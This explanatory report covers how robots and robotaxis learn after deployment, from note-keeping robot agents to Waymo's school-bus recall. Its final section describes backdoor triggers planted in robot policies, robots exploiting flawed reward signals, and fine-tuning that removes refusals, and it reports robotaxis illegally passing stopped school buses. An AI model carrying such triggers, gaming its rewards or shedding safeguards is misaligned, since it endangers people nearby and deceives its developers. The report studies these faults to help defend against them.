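ENPIRE stores some of what it learns in code and some in neural network weights. On Push-T, the agents wrote rules for seeing and pushing the block, and what they learned stayed in readable code. For pin insertion, they also trained neural networks by imitation and reinforcement learning. Among the ideas the paper highlights, a term that keeps the trained policy close to demonstrated actions helped most, raising the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. The resulting skill is stored in the weights of a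 small policy built for one task, and the code records how to train it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) puts ENPIRE among systems that revise the training procedure itself, while robot tasks, resets and safety limits stay fixed.

The clearest use of external memory was between tasks. After pin insertion, the agents wrote a summary of how their training methods had developed. Xiao and colleagues then deleted the recordings, logs and trained weights and gave only this summary to agents starting a new task, fitting a graphics card into a motherboard. These agents reached a high success rate, but there is no matching score for agents that started from nothing, so it is hard to tell how much the summary helped.

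In simulation, an agent also improved Nvidia's GR00T without retraining it. The agent added code that moved the gripper above an object before GR00T took over for the grasp. The strategy later worked on a real robot that picked up scissors to cut a zip tie. Because the lesson is stored as code, anyone can read it or delete it.

### A reasoning model that keeps notes

Zeng and colleagues went further and let a general-purpose reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, control the robot arms directly. In their system, LEXP, the model receives images from three cameras and the positions of the arms, then returns one movement at a time, up to 100 per trial.

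A planner and an experience module guide the model and carry lessons from one attempt to the next:

1. The planner divides the task into steps that a photograph could confirm, such as "the paper is in the bin". It judges from the current images which step comes next and proposes a method.
2. The experience module compares the method with what the robot did and what the cameras show. It writes a short piece of advice for the next movement, which the system uses once and discards.
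3. The same module can record a lesson for later. The entry holds what happened, when the lesson applies, what would make it invalid, what the evidence leaves open, and references to the attempts behind it. New evidence can replace an old entry.
4. Before a later attempt at the same task, the system can select and condense earlier lessons and start the robot with those.

If a lesson conflicts with the current images, the module is instructed to trust the images.

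The bread task shows how this can help. The robot had to pick up pieces of bread with tongs, but the cameras did not show the tips of the tongs clearly. In the first attempt, it turned the tongs to get a better view after 333 seconds. The module recorded when such inspection was useful. In the next two attempts, the robot moved the camera on its free wrist to inspect the tongs after 88 and 83 seconds. Three attempts in a row can't prove that the stored lesson caused the change, but the robot's stated intentions are consistent with that explanation.

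Zeng and colleagues tested 12 tasks on a real two-armed robot, with three trials each. They compared the full system with two alternatives: Astra without memory, and Astra with a plain record of its earlier observations, movements and results.

| Tasks | No memory | Plain record | LEXP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a ball, cable tie, key and hex key | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Standing up a bottle, reaching a distant toy | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
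| Lifting a potato chip unbroken | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Bread with tongs, sorting, searching drawers | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Sweeping up, folding a towel | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All 12 tasks | 2 of 36 | 19 of 36 | 23 of 36 |

Most of the improvement came from the simple log of the robot's movements, which is enough to keep it from repeating a grasp that has just missed. Planning and stored lessons added four successes in 36 trials, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

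All of that net gain came from the three tasks in the fourth row, which take several steps and require the robot to remember things such as which drawers it has already opened. When Zeng and colleagues removed the stored lessons but kept the planner and the advice, success on these tasks fell from 7 of 9 to 3 of 9, no better than with the plain record. Without the planner, it fell to 4 of 9. The results suggest that lessons help on long tasks, but nine trials per version are too few to confirm it.

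The benefit also depends on the model that reads the record. With the plain record, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, while OpenAI's older Sol 5.6 succeeded in none. Sol was slightly worse at picking up small objects when it had the record.

LEXP is also slow because it needs a new decision from a large model for every movement, so it could not catch a cup that starts to slip. A policy that runs 30 times a second might catch it, and ENPIRE's agents can write or train such a policy because they reason between attempts.

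### Tested repairs and stored capsules

A stored lesson is more useful if someone checks it first. ASPIRE, another system from Nvidia and several universities, has coding agents write robot programs and collects their successful repairs in a skill library. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that detected a radio on a table but did not approach it. The logs showed that its target lay within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the collision-avoidance software rejected every route. The agent wrote a routine that tries other directions of approach. A library entry contains the symptom, the repair, the conditions for using it and, where useful, a sketch of the code.

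ASPIRE adds a repair to its library only after a second agent reproduces the repair's success on the original task. With this library, ASPIRE succeeded 31% of the time on unfamiliar long tasks in simulation, compared with 4% for earlier coding agents. Those agents also differ from ASPIRE in other ways, so not all of the gap can be credited to the stored skills.

A test on a real robot better isolates the effect of the skill library. In *From self-improving agents to self-improving robots* (2026), Dickson reports that a skill learned in simulation raised success at lifting a soda can from 13 to 19 of 20 trials and cut the text the agent had to process while debugging by almost 90%. On a drawer task, the agent never succeeded without the stored skill but succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with it.

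Skylark Labs, a company that sells AI for physical systems, stores experience in what it calls capsules. Each capsule links something the machine perceives to an action, and the software adjusts the stored action to the geometry of a new scene. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026), the company claims that capsules collected on the device raised action success by 13.9 percentage points, and that success on earlier tasks in a simulator fell by 0.5 points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA. These are the company's own figures, and the first comes from its own dataset. Skylark limits the claim to situations slightly outside the training data.

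### Forgetting without any change to the weights

A fixed model can't suffer catastrophic forgetting in its weights, because nothing overwrites them. The robot can still get worse at an old task if it consults the wrong note. Suppose it makes tea successfully 95% of the time with the right note and 50% of the time without it. If the software finds the right note in 98% of attempts, the robot succeeds 94% of the time. If hundreds of similar notes about kettles, jugs and shakers then accumulate and the software finds the right one only 80% of the time, success falls to 86%. This drop would look like forgetting in a test on old tasks, even though the weights and the original note are unchanged.

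Most of the published tests would not detect this kind of loss. Zeng and colleagues did not retest early tasks after the robot had gathered lessons from later ones. Lu and colleagues reran earlier tasks with the completed library, but only those with low scores, so their test can show whether new entries help but not whether they spoil a task that used to go well. Skylark measured performance on earlier tasks and found a loss of half a point, which could be chance or could mean that new capsules occasionally replaced better responses.

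A household robot that saved five lessons a day would also accumulate about 9,000 in five years. At 150 tokens each (word fragments that language models process), they would total nearly 1.4 million tokens, more than the million that Lu and colleagues' agent could take in at once. The software would have to choose which lessons to load, and it could pick the wrong ones.

Old entries can also become false. LEXP's rule of trusting the cameras helps when the owner has moved a chair, but the cameras can't show that the cups are now in a different closed cupboard. ASPIRE's repair for the radio depends on a safety margin in the route-planning software, which an update could change without anyone remembering that the entry relies on it.

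Studies of software agents give some idea of how serious these problems are, although these agents work with text and websites instead of robot arms. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) identifies two ways that stored experience can mislead an agent: errors spread from old records to new ones, and the agent reuses experience that doesn't fit the current task. Selectively adding and deleting records improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler rules.

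*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested several kinds of memory on three language models. One method, ExpeL, stores general lessons drawn from past attempts. Compared with having no memory, it raised one model's success rate on text-based simulations of household tasks from 70.4% to 88.0%, but cut another's from 29.3% to 7.2%. In seven of nine comparisons, plain records of what happened did better than the rules the agent had inferred from them. This fits LEXP's results, where most of the gain came from the plain record.

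Even with better retrieval, a robot may lack the skill to follow a stored lesson. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that managing context and preventing forgetting are only part of the problem, because a learning system should also become more competent as the world changes. LEXP never folded the towel or swept up the debris, with or without memory. A note can include the instruction to hold both corners, but a model that can't coordinate two arms well enough to do it may need retraining.

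### Lessons that people can read and delete

The strongest argument for external memory is that people can inspect it. If a robot has learned to hold knives by the blade, an engineer can search for the entry, read the attempts behind it and delete it. If the habit were stored in the model's weights, the engineer would have to retrain the robot and then check that nothing else had changed. The owner who moved the cups could correct one line instead of waiting for new training to outweigh a year of old examples.

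Written lessons can also remain useful after the model that produced them is replaced. Lu and colleagues used a model from Anthropic in their main simulated tests, but the agent that applied ASPIRE's simulated skills to a real robot used one from OpenAI. The robot also had different arms and control software. A company that replaces a policy has no similarly simple way to transfer what the old weights contained.

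However, a robot may relearn a bad rule after an engineer deletes it. Suppose a robot concludes from one sticky shaker that it should lift every shaker by the cap, and does so for a month. If an engineer then deletes the rule, the system may infer it again from that month's records, which are full of shakers lifted by the cap. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction, and they found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it. To prevent this, the engineer would also have to find the records made under the bad rule and any other rules drawn from them.

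One proposed remedy is to store only the records, write new guidance from them for each task, and discard that guidance afterwards. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine comparisons. But the stored records still include the bad ones and any private images. A short written lesson reveals less than the records do, although it can still contain private details, such as where a family keeps its medicine.

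At 20 seconds an entry, one person would also need about 50 hours to read a memory of 9,000 entries, and few owners would read even a hundred. A reader also can't be sure how the model will apply an entry, or how it will combine two entries that each look harmless. A robot tested with an empty memory can behave differently six months later with the same weights, so a developer would need to test the memory and the model together, and retest them when either changes.

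## How a robotaxi fleet was updated to stop for school buses

Robotaxi companies separate learning from driving. The cars record what happens on the road, engineers change the software, and every car then receives the same release. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, used this process in late 2025 after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Two federal agencies and a school district examined the incidents, so the public record of the update and what followed it is unusually full.

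When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped while these signals are active.

### From the first passes to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judges that similar incidents had probably happened before.

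The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check video from the cameras on its buses, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, but the video showed Waymo cars passing buses illegally from the first week of classes in August. Atlanta's schools later counted nine passes since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Austin had found 12 illegal passes by 29 October, when it wrote to Waymo to demand a solution and $2,100 in unpaid fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

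Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's own chronology. In October, engineers studying a rise in school bus incidents traced it to a software fault. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the fix reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, and the company filed the report, which covers 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

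By then every affected car already had the new software. Waymo owns the cars, so it had no customers to notify. Waymo had also updated its cars before an earlier recall, with a longer delay between the two. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May, covered software that predated a November 2024 release. A software recall can therefore publicly record a change that the cars received weeks or months earlier.

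### How one change spoiled another behaviour

Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

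The damage resembles catastrophic forgetting, but Waymo has not said whether the August change involved retraining. Either way, the episode weakens the case for the modular designs that Mendez Mendez favoured, because an unchanged module can still produce the wrong behaviour if another module starts sending it different inputs.

The fault can't have caused every pass. The passes in the first week of classes happened before most cars had the August release, and Atlanta's count goes back to May. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that Austin alone had filmed 19 passes between 19 August and 14 November. Waymo also explained the Atlanta incident differently. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo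 said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, a problem that needs a different repair from a fault that lets a car drive on after detecting the sign.

### Retraining or a rule

Waymo's account of the correction fits the usual way in which road fleets change:

1. The cars record sensor data and the software's decisions, and the company monitors these records for unusual events. Waymo's monitoring found a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus on 22 September and then drove on.
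2. Engineers search the fleet's records for similar events and check whether they are becoming more common.
3. They rewrite a rule, or add examples to the training data and retrain a network.
4. They test the new version on recorded drives and in simulation.
5. The company sends the release to some cars first and then to the rest, while it watches for new problems.

Waymo mentions "successful validation" before the November release but gives no details of the tests. Recorded drives alone would have been a poor test of this correction. If the new version waits in a replay of a drive where the old version passed the bus, the recorded traffic behind still moves as though the car had left, and may run into the car. A simulator can make the other vehicles react, but the result depends on how realistically they do so.

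The public record also does not show what the engineers changed. Waymo says only that its cars no longer prioritise getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. The engineers could have done this with a written rule, with a higher penalty for moving in the planning software, or by retraining a network on more examples of stopped buses. The correction took only a few weeks, which would be consistent with a written rule, but a large company could also retrain a network in that time. In a request for information on 3 December, NHTSA (2025) told Waymo to describe in detail every relevant design change since March 2020, along with its tests and the number of stopped school buses that each car had encountered.

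A rule such as "stay still while the stop arm is out" applies even on streets that nobody has recorded, and an engineer can read it. But it does nothing if the cameras and networks fail to detect the arm. Retraining the networks could improve detection, though it could also make them worse at recognising other things.

### Passes after the update

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to assure Austin's schools that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district replied that it had counted 19 passes, about 1.5 a week, and that five had happened since Waymo's letter. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Austin ISD (2025) demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

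Those five passes are only weak evidence that the correction failed. The last of the 19 passes happened by 14 November, and the rollout ended on 17 November, so the cars may still have had the old software. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop operating during school hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

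The next pass is harder to explain because it happened on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo had updated every car. In a Reuters report carried by Republic World (2025), the district described this pass and said that Waymo refused to halt operations around schools. The district had counted 24 passes by 14 January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, although Education Week gave 23 at the end of that month. If 24 is right, Austin's buses recorded five more passes in about eight weeks. That is a lower weekly rate than before, but the schools were closed for part of that time, and five events are too few to measure a trend.

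Waymo may also have collected new data. According to Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous website and therefore a weak source, the district gathered buses for half a day in mid-December so that Waymo could record their signals. Waymo could have used any recordings to retrain a network or only to test one.

The best-documented of the later passes involved a person's mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus during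 the same stop.

The November correction, as Waymo described it, would not have prevented this. It dealt with a car that moved to get out of the way, whereas this car waited until a person gave it the wrong information. Engineers could train the network to recognise the signals without asking, or change how the assistants work. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It is also examining a pass on 14 January and has added another from 25 March, Talk1370 reported. When the investigation opened, Koopman predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

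On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is hidden and that opening a query is not a finding against the company.

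Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, while NHTSA opened its query almost a year after the correction. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the correction and 30 in the 12 months after (invented numbers), most would have come after it even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters. Waymo's lack of citations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a car can pass a bus without being cited, and the first event in Waymo's own chronology led to no citation.

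The public figures also can't show whether Waymo's cars are better than people at stopping for school buses. School Bus Fleet reports thousands of violations around Austin's buses that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, but human drivers also meet far more buses. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He also said that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

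A company can also restrict where its cars drive while it works on a fix. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it took its cars off all US freeways after they had entered closed lanes and California had barred them from its freeways. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo filed a recall on 19 November while still working on the remedy. Austin's schools had asked for a much smaller restriction a year earlier.

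### Why rare events are hard to learn from

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet meets a certain kind of event once every 100,000 miles. A million miles of driving would then yield about ten examples. At an average of 25 miles an hour, those miles take 40,000 hours, and if each event lasts 20 seconds, the ten examples fill just over three minutes. A network trained on all the recordings equally would learn very little from them.

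Developers can show the network these examples more often, but repetition doesn't add variety. A stopped bus might face the same way as the robotaxi or the opposite way, in daylight or darkness, on a narrow road or a wide one, which makes eight combinations. If all eight are equally likely, each has a 26% chance of not appearing in ten random examples, so on average about two of the eight will be missing. With so few examples, the network may also learn something irrelevant, such as the look of one street.

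Waymo has more data than this. It told Education Week that its cars have thousands of school bus encounters every week. Failures are rare by comparison. If the cars met 3,000 stopped buses in a week and passed three illegally, they would behave correctly 99.9% of the time. The engineers would have plenty of recordings of cars that waited, but very few of the situations in which a car drives on.

Someone also has to find the failures, because when the software calculates that the car should go, nothing prompts the car to flag the event. Waymo's monitoring caught some illegal passes, but Austin found the ones there with cameras on its school buses.

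### Tesla's search through its customers' driving

A larger fleet encounters more rare events, and Tesla can collect data from its customers' cars. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, explained that a new network can run in the background of these cars without controlling them, which Tesla calls shadow mode. The cars sent back video when one of 221 triggers fired, for example when the radar and cameras disagreed. Tesla labelled the clips, retrained the network and sent it out again. After seven rounds, it had a million videos of about ten seconds each. According to Tesla's privacy notice, cars share such clips only if their owners consent.

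Tesla's cars, like Waymo's, collect data, and the company does the training. Unlike a driverless taxi, though, a Tesla usually has a driver. When the driver brakes and the background network would have kept going, the recording may contain both the network's mistake and the driver's correction.

But drivers don't always obey traffic law. In the Austin incident of 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus. A network that imitated ordinary drivers on that street would learn to pass it too, unless someone removed those examples or gave more weight to drivers who stopped.

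In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose driver-assistance software could let them roll slowly through stop signs, as many drivers do, and disabled that function with an update. A similar fix would be harder now. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of its software replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code for city driving with a single network trained on millions of video clips. Such a network has no separate rolling-stop function to switch off, so engineers would have to retrain it or add a check on its output.

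These are Tesla's own descriptions, and they do not show how much the customers' clips improved its cars' handling of any particular rare event.

### Learning from simulated mistakes

Even a good recording of a failure doesn't contain the action that the car should have taken. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, present a method called R2LPL that works this out in simulation. Their planner chooses among 4,096 ready-made paths, each four seconds long. It first learned from human driving and then went through repeated rounds of correction:

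1. The planner drives through scenes based on real traffic recordings. The program flags crashes, departures from the road, near misses, and moments when the planner's behaviour conflicts with that of the human driver in the recording.
2. For each crash or departure from the road, the program goes back up to four seconds, because the mistake often happens well before the crash.
3. At each of those moments it scores alternative paths for safety, staying on the road, following the route, progress and comfort. If the car is still close to where the human driver was, similarity to the human's path makes up 80% of the final score. If the car is far away, the human's path counts for nothing, because it starts from a different place.
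4. If no path is acceptable, the program discards that moment. Otherwise the planner trains on the best alternatives.

To protect what the planner has already learned, each round minimises four errors together:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + L_{\text{replay}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{match}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{human}}$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new corrections and $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the error on up to 4,096 stored ones. $L_{\text{match}}$ measures how far the planner's scores for the stored situations have moved from the scores saved with them. Keeping it small also preserves what the planner learned about bad paths. $L_{\text{human}}$ is the error on the original human driving. The program divides the store about equally among types of scene and types of mistake, so that common events do not push out rare ones.

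On 272 difficult scenes, the planner's overall score rose from 60.7 to 83.5 out of 100 after five rounds. Replaying the human drivers' movements scores 86.0. When Gong and colleagues trained on the new corrections without the protective terms, the score reached 79.5 in the fourth round and fell to 76.2 in the fifth, which suggests that the planner was forgetting some of what it had learned. Further training on human driving from the same scenes left the score almost unchanged, at 60.8.

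The overall score hides some trade-offs. After one round, the collision-avoidance score had risen from 75.6 to 91.4, but the progress score had fallen from 94.8 to 74.7, so the planner had become safer partly by making less progress. It later recovered most of that progress. Between the third and fifth rounds, the overall score rose by almost three points while the collision-avoidance score fell from 94.9 to 93.2. A company that compared only the overall scores would release the later version and accept slightly more collisions.

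Gong and colleagues tested the planner on the same scenes they used to correct it, so the results show that it can stop repeating known mistakes, but not how it would do on new streets. They also ran the corrected planner through the scenes with simulated traffic that reacted to it, and its score rose from 65.3 to 78.4, which is some evidence that it had learned more than the recorded movements of the other cars.

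The method would need another measure for school buses. None of the five used to score the paths accounts for a stop arm, so a car that passed a bus smoothly without hitting anyone could score well on all of them. The comparison with the human driver might reveal the mistake if the human had stopped.

### Robots that improve from their own driving

Some small robots do learn on board. In *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Mobile Robot Navigation*, Liu, Xiao and Stone (2020) let a conventional planner steer a robot and added a small network to help where the planner struggled. When the robot gets stuck or crawls, the program searches the robot's recent movements for a similar position in which it drove well, and the network learns from that stored example. At each moment, the robot carries out either the planner's command or the network's, whichever scores higher. AGIBOT's fleet later used failures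 to search for successes in much the same way.

To keep the robot from forgetting earlier places, the program stores a few examples from each. Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's error in the new place, which is the direction of weight change that raises the error fastest, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient in an earlier place. Training moves the weights against $g$. If the product $g \cdot g_{\text{old}}$ is negative, that step would raise the error in the old place. With one earlier place, the program then replaces $g$ with the nearest harmless direction:

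$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}\;g_{\text{old}}$$

For a network with only two weights, suppose $g = (3, 1)$ and $g_{\text{old}} = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is −2, so the updates for the two places conflict. The formula gives $\tilde{g} = (2, 2)$, whose dot product with $g_{\text{old}}$ is zero. A small step against $\tilde{g}$ still reduces the error in the new place and leaves the error on the old examples almost unchanged.

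Later robots start from much larger models. In *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild* (2025), Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine pretrained a navigation policy with reinforcement learning on stored data, then let the robot keep improving it in the place where it worked. In *AllDayNav* (2026), a robot sets its own practice tasks. It picks goals from its memory of a building, drives to them, and gets a reward based on how closely its view matches a picture of the goal.

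Robotaxis do not learn this way, partly because of vehicle approval rules and partly because their mistakes can do far more harm than a small robot's. A two-tonne car at 35 miles an hour, the speed limit on the Austin street, carries roughly 12,000 times as much kinetic energy as a 20-kilogram robot at walking pace.

The car can also learn the wrong behavior from its own experience. When a robot gets stuck, the failure is easy to detect. But a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody and arrives sooner, so if it learned from such outcomes by itself, it could learn to pass more buses.

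Separate learning would also make faults harder to correct. Waymo could identify the affected cars by the dates of two releases because they all ran the same software. If the 3,067 cars had each learned separately, engineers would have had 3,067 versions to examine, and a correction that worked in one might have failed in another. A car could more safely learn facts about places, such as that a school bus stops on a certain street just before eight, and slow down there. Engineers could check each fact before sharing it with the fleet, and delete it when the bus route changes.

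## Bad data, wrong rewards and lost safety behaviour

Waymo's engineers accidentally introduced the school bus fault through an ordinary software change. When a machine keeps learning, training can also introduce faults that nobody wrote. Some of these faults leave the success rate unchanged or even raise it, so a developer who watches only that rate would approve them.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a fault that someone plants in a model during training. The model works normally until a trigger, which is a particular object or pattern, appears in its camera images, and then it fails. *BadVLA* (2025) tests such an attack on four variants of OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion weights, in the four LIBERO suites. The triggers were a red mug, a red stick and a block of pixels added to the image.

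Without a trigger in view, the tampered models succeeded in 93% to 100% of attempts, about as often as the originals. With a trigger, their success rate fell to between zero and 5%, while the trigger objects had almost no effect on the original models. The arm began moving normally and then gradually strayed, so a person watching might have mistaken the failure for an ordinary error. A second model, SpatialVLA, fell from 70% success to zero on three simpler tasks. All these tests ran in simulation.

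The researchers tried heavy image compression and added noise as defences, but these barely weakened the attack. Further fine-tuning on clean data from a different LIBERO suite didn't remove it either. The lowest published score after fine-tuning was 71%, but the scores combine the damage done by the trigger with the model's success without it. Working backwards from the formula shows that this score was low because the model hadn't learned the new tasks very well. With the trigger in view, success was still zero in every new suite. A company that downloads a tampered model and fine-tunes it on its own clean data could therefore pass the trigger on to every robot it sells.

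The attacker needed extensive access, including the model's weights and control over its training. An outside firm hired to train a robot's policy would have that access, but the owner of one robot in a fleet would not. When the researchers tried a simpler attack that only mixed altered examples into the training data, the models failed at everything, with or without the trigger, which any basic test would have caught. *State Backdoor* (2026) also notes that earlier attacks on VLAs relied on synthetic data and access to the training system. *BadVLA* is therefore good evidence against trusting a model from an unknown source, but weak evidence that a customer could plant a trigger through a robot's uploads.

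The attacks are becoming more specific, however. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports that earlier triggers mostly made robots fail at a task or open the gripper. Its own attack aims to make a robot carry out a long sequence of movements the attacker has chosen. Bad data can also do serious damage without an attacker, as corrections from a single robot did to AGIBOT's stool-assembly policy.

### Rewards for the wrong result

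Reinforcement learning depends on a correct signal of success. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a well-known case in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. They saw only one angle, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Developers now want to use reward models instead of people to label robots' attempts. These are networks that score a video of each attempt against the instruction. They would remove one of the main costs of practice on real robots, but a robot could then learn the wrong behaviour from the reward model's errors.

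*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error on a physical robot arm. The robot had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table, and it succeeded 20% of the time before practice. About 40 minutes of practice raised its success rate to 55% with an existing reward model, RoboReward, and to 85% with the paper's own model, also called Robometer. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

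Robometer has a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's scores as the reward. They then ran 120 trials on a physical arm for each kind of training. The last column counts attempts in which the robot opened another drawer and failed the task.

| Reward used in training | Task success | Wrong drawer |
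| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with the other drawers reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer made the robot succeed more often, but it almost tripled how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. A developer who tracked only the success rate would not have noticed that this error had become more common.

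Testing the reward model beforehand might not have helped. In simulation, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but in most of the failures the robot had achieved very little. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula of the same form as the one behind LWD, AGIBOT's fleet method. Training changes the frequency $p$ of each outcome according to its score $r$:

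$$p_{\text{new}} \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

In simulation, the starting policy opened the correct drawer in 17% of attempts, with an average score of 0.64, and the wrong drawer in 14%, with an average score of 0.61. It opened neither in the other 69%, which scored about 0.18 on average. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. If every attempt got the average score for its outcome, training with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise the correct drawer to 30% of attempts and the wrong one to 23%. The actual training runs ended at about 27% and 25%. Both outcomes became more common because both scored well above the many attempts that opened neither drawer.

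This suggests a check that takes little effort before training. The developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted the outcome of all nine of Luo and colleagues' main experiments, and they made seven of those predictions before training. But the developer has to know which kind of failure to look for.

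Their fix, in the last row of the table, works only in simulation, because a robot practising in a real kitchen has no copy of the scene to edit. After each simulated attempt, the program moves every object not named in the instruction back to where it started, renders the images again and scores the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, proposes scoring each new version of a policy with several judges that were not used to train it. This should expose a policy that has learned one judge's quirks. It would work less well in the drawer task, where RoboReward and Robometer made the same mistake, because a panel of the two could give the same wrong answer.

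### When training weakens or bypasses safeguards

Further training can also remove a model's safe behaviour. Language models provide the clearest measurements, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests and can easily count the refusals. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples left a model refusing fewer than 30% of harmful requests. Models can also lose refusals without training on harmful data. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes this loss as a known effect of fine-tuning on a specialised subject.

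VLAs often start from models that also process language, but refusing a request in words is different from not acting on it. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLAs avoid dangerous actions, using pairs of tasks that need almost the same movements, one safe and one dangerous, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They fine-tuned four VLAs on only the safe tasks. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones.

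The same thing happened on a physical arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby and harmless substitutes for the other dangers. After fine-tuning on safe tasks, $\pi_0$ completed 46.0% of the safe requests and 39.6% of the dangerous ones, over five kinds of task with 100 trials per condition. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of examples in which the robot approached and then withdrew, the model completed 0.4% of the dangerous requests and about as many of the safe ones as before. In simulation, the model refused less reliably when the safe and dangerous versions looked much alike.

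Early in training the models rarely completed the dangerous tasks, probably because they could not yet do much of anything. They then learned a skill, and nothing in the data limited it to safe uses, so these results don't show that fine-tuning destroyed a safeguard. The danger to a person next to the robot is much the same either way, but the remedy differs, because experience replay can preserve refusals only if the stored data contain them.

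A robot can also look safe because it is clumsy. In simulation, $\pi_0$ completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the point just before harm in 61%. If later practice made its grasp steadier, many of those near misses would become accidents. A developer who counted only completed tasks would record a sudden loss of safety, even though the robot had been attempting the same tasks all along.

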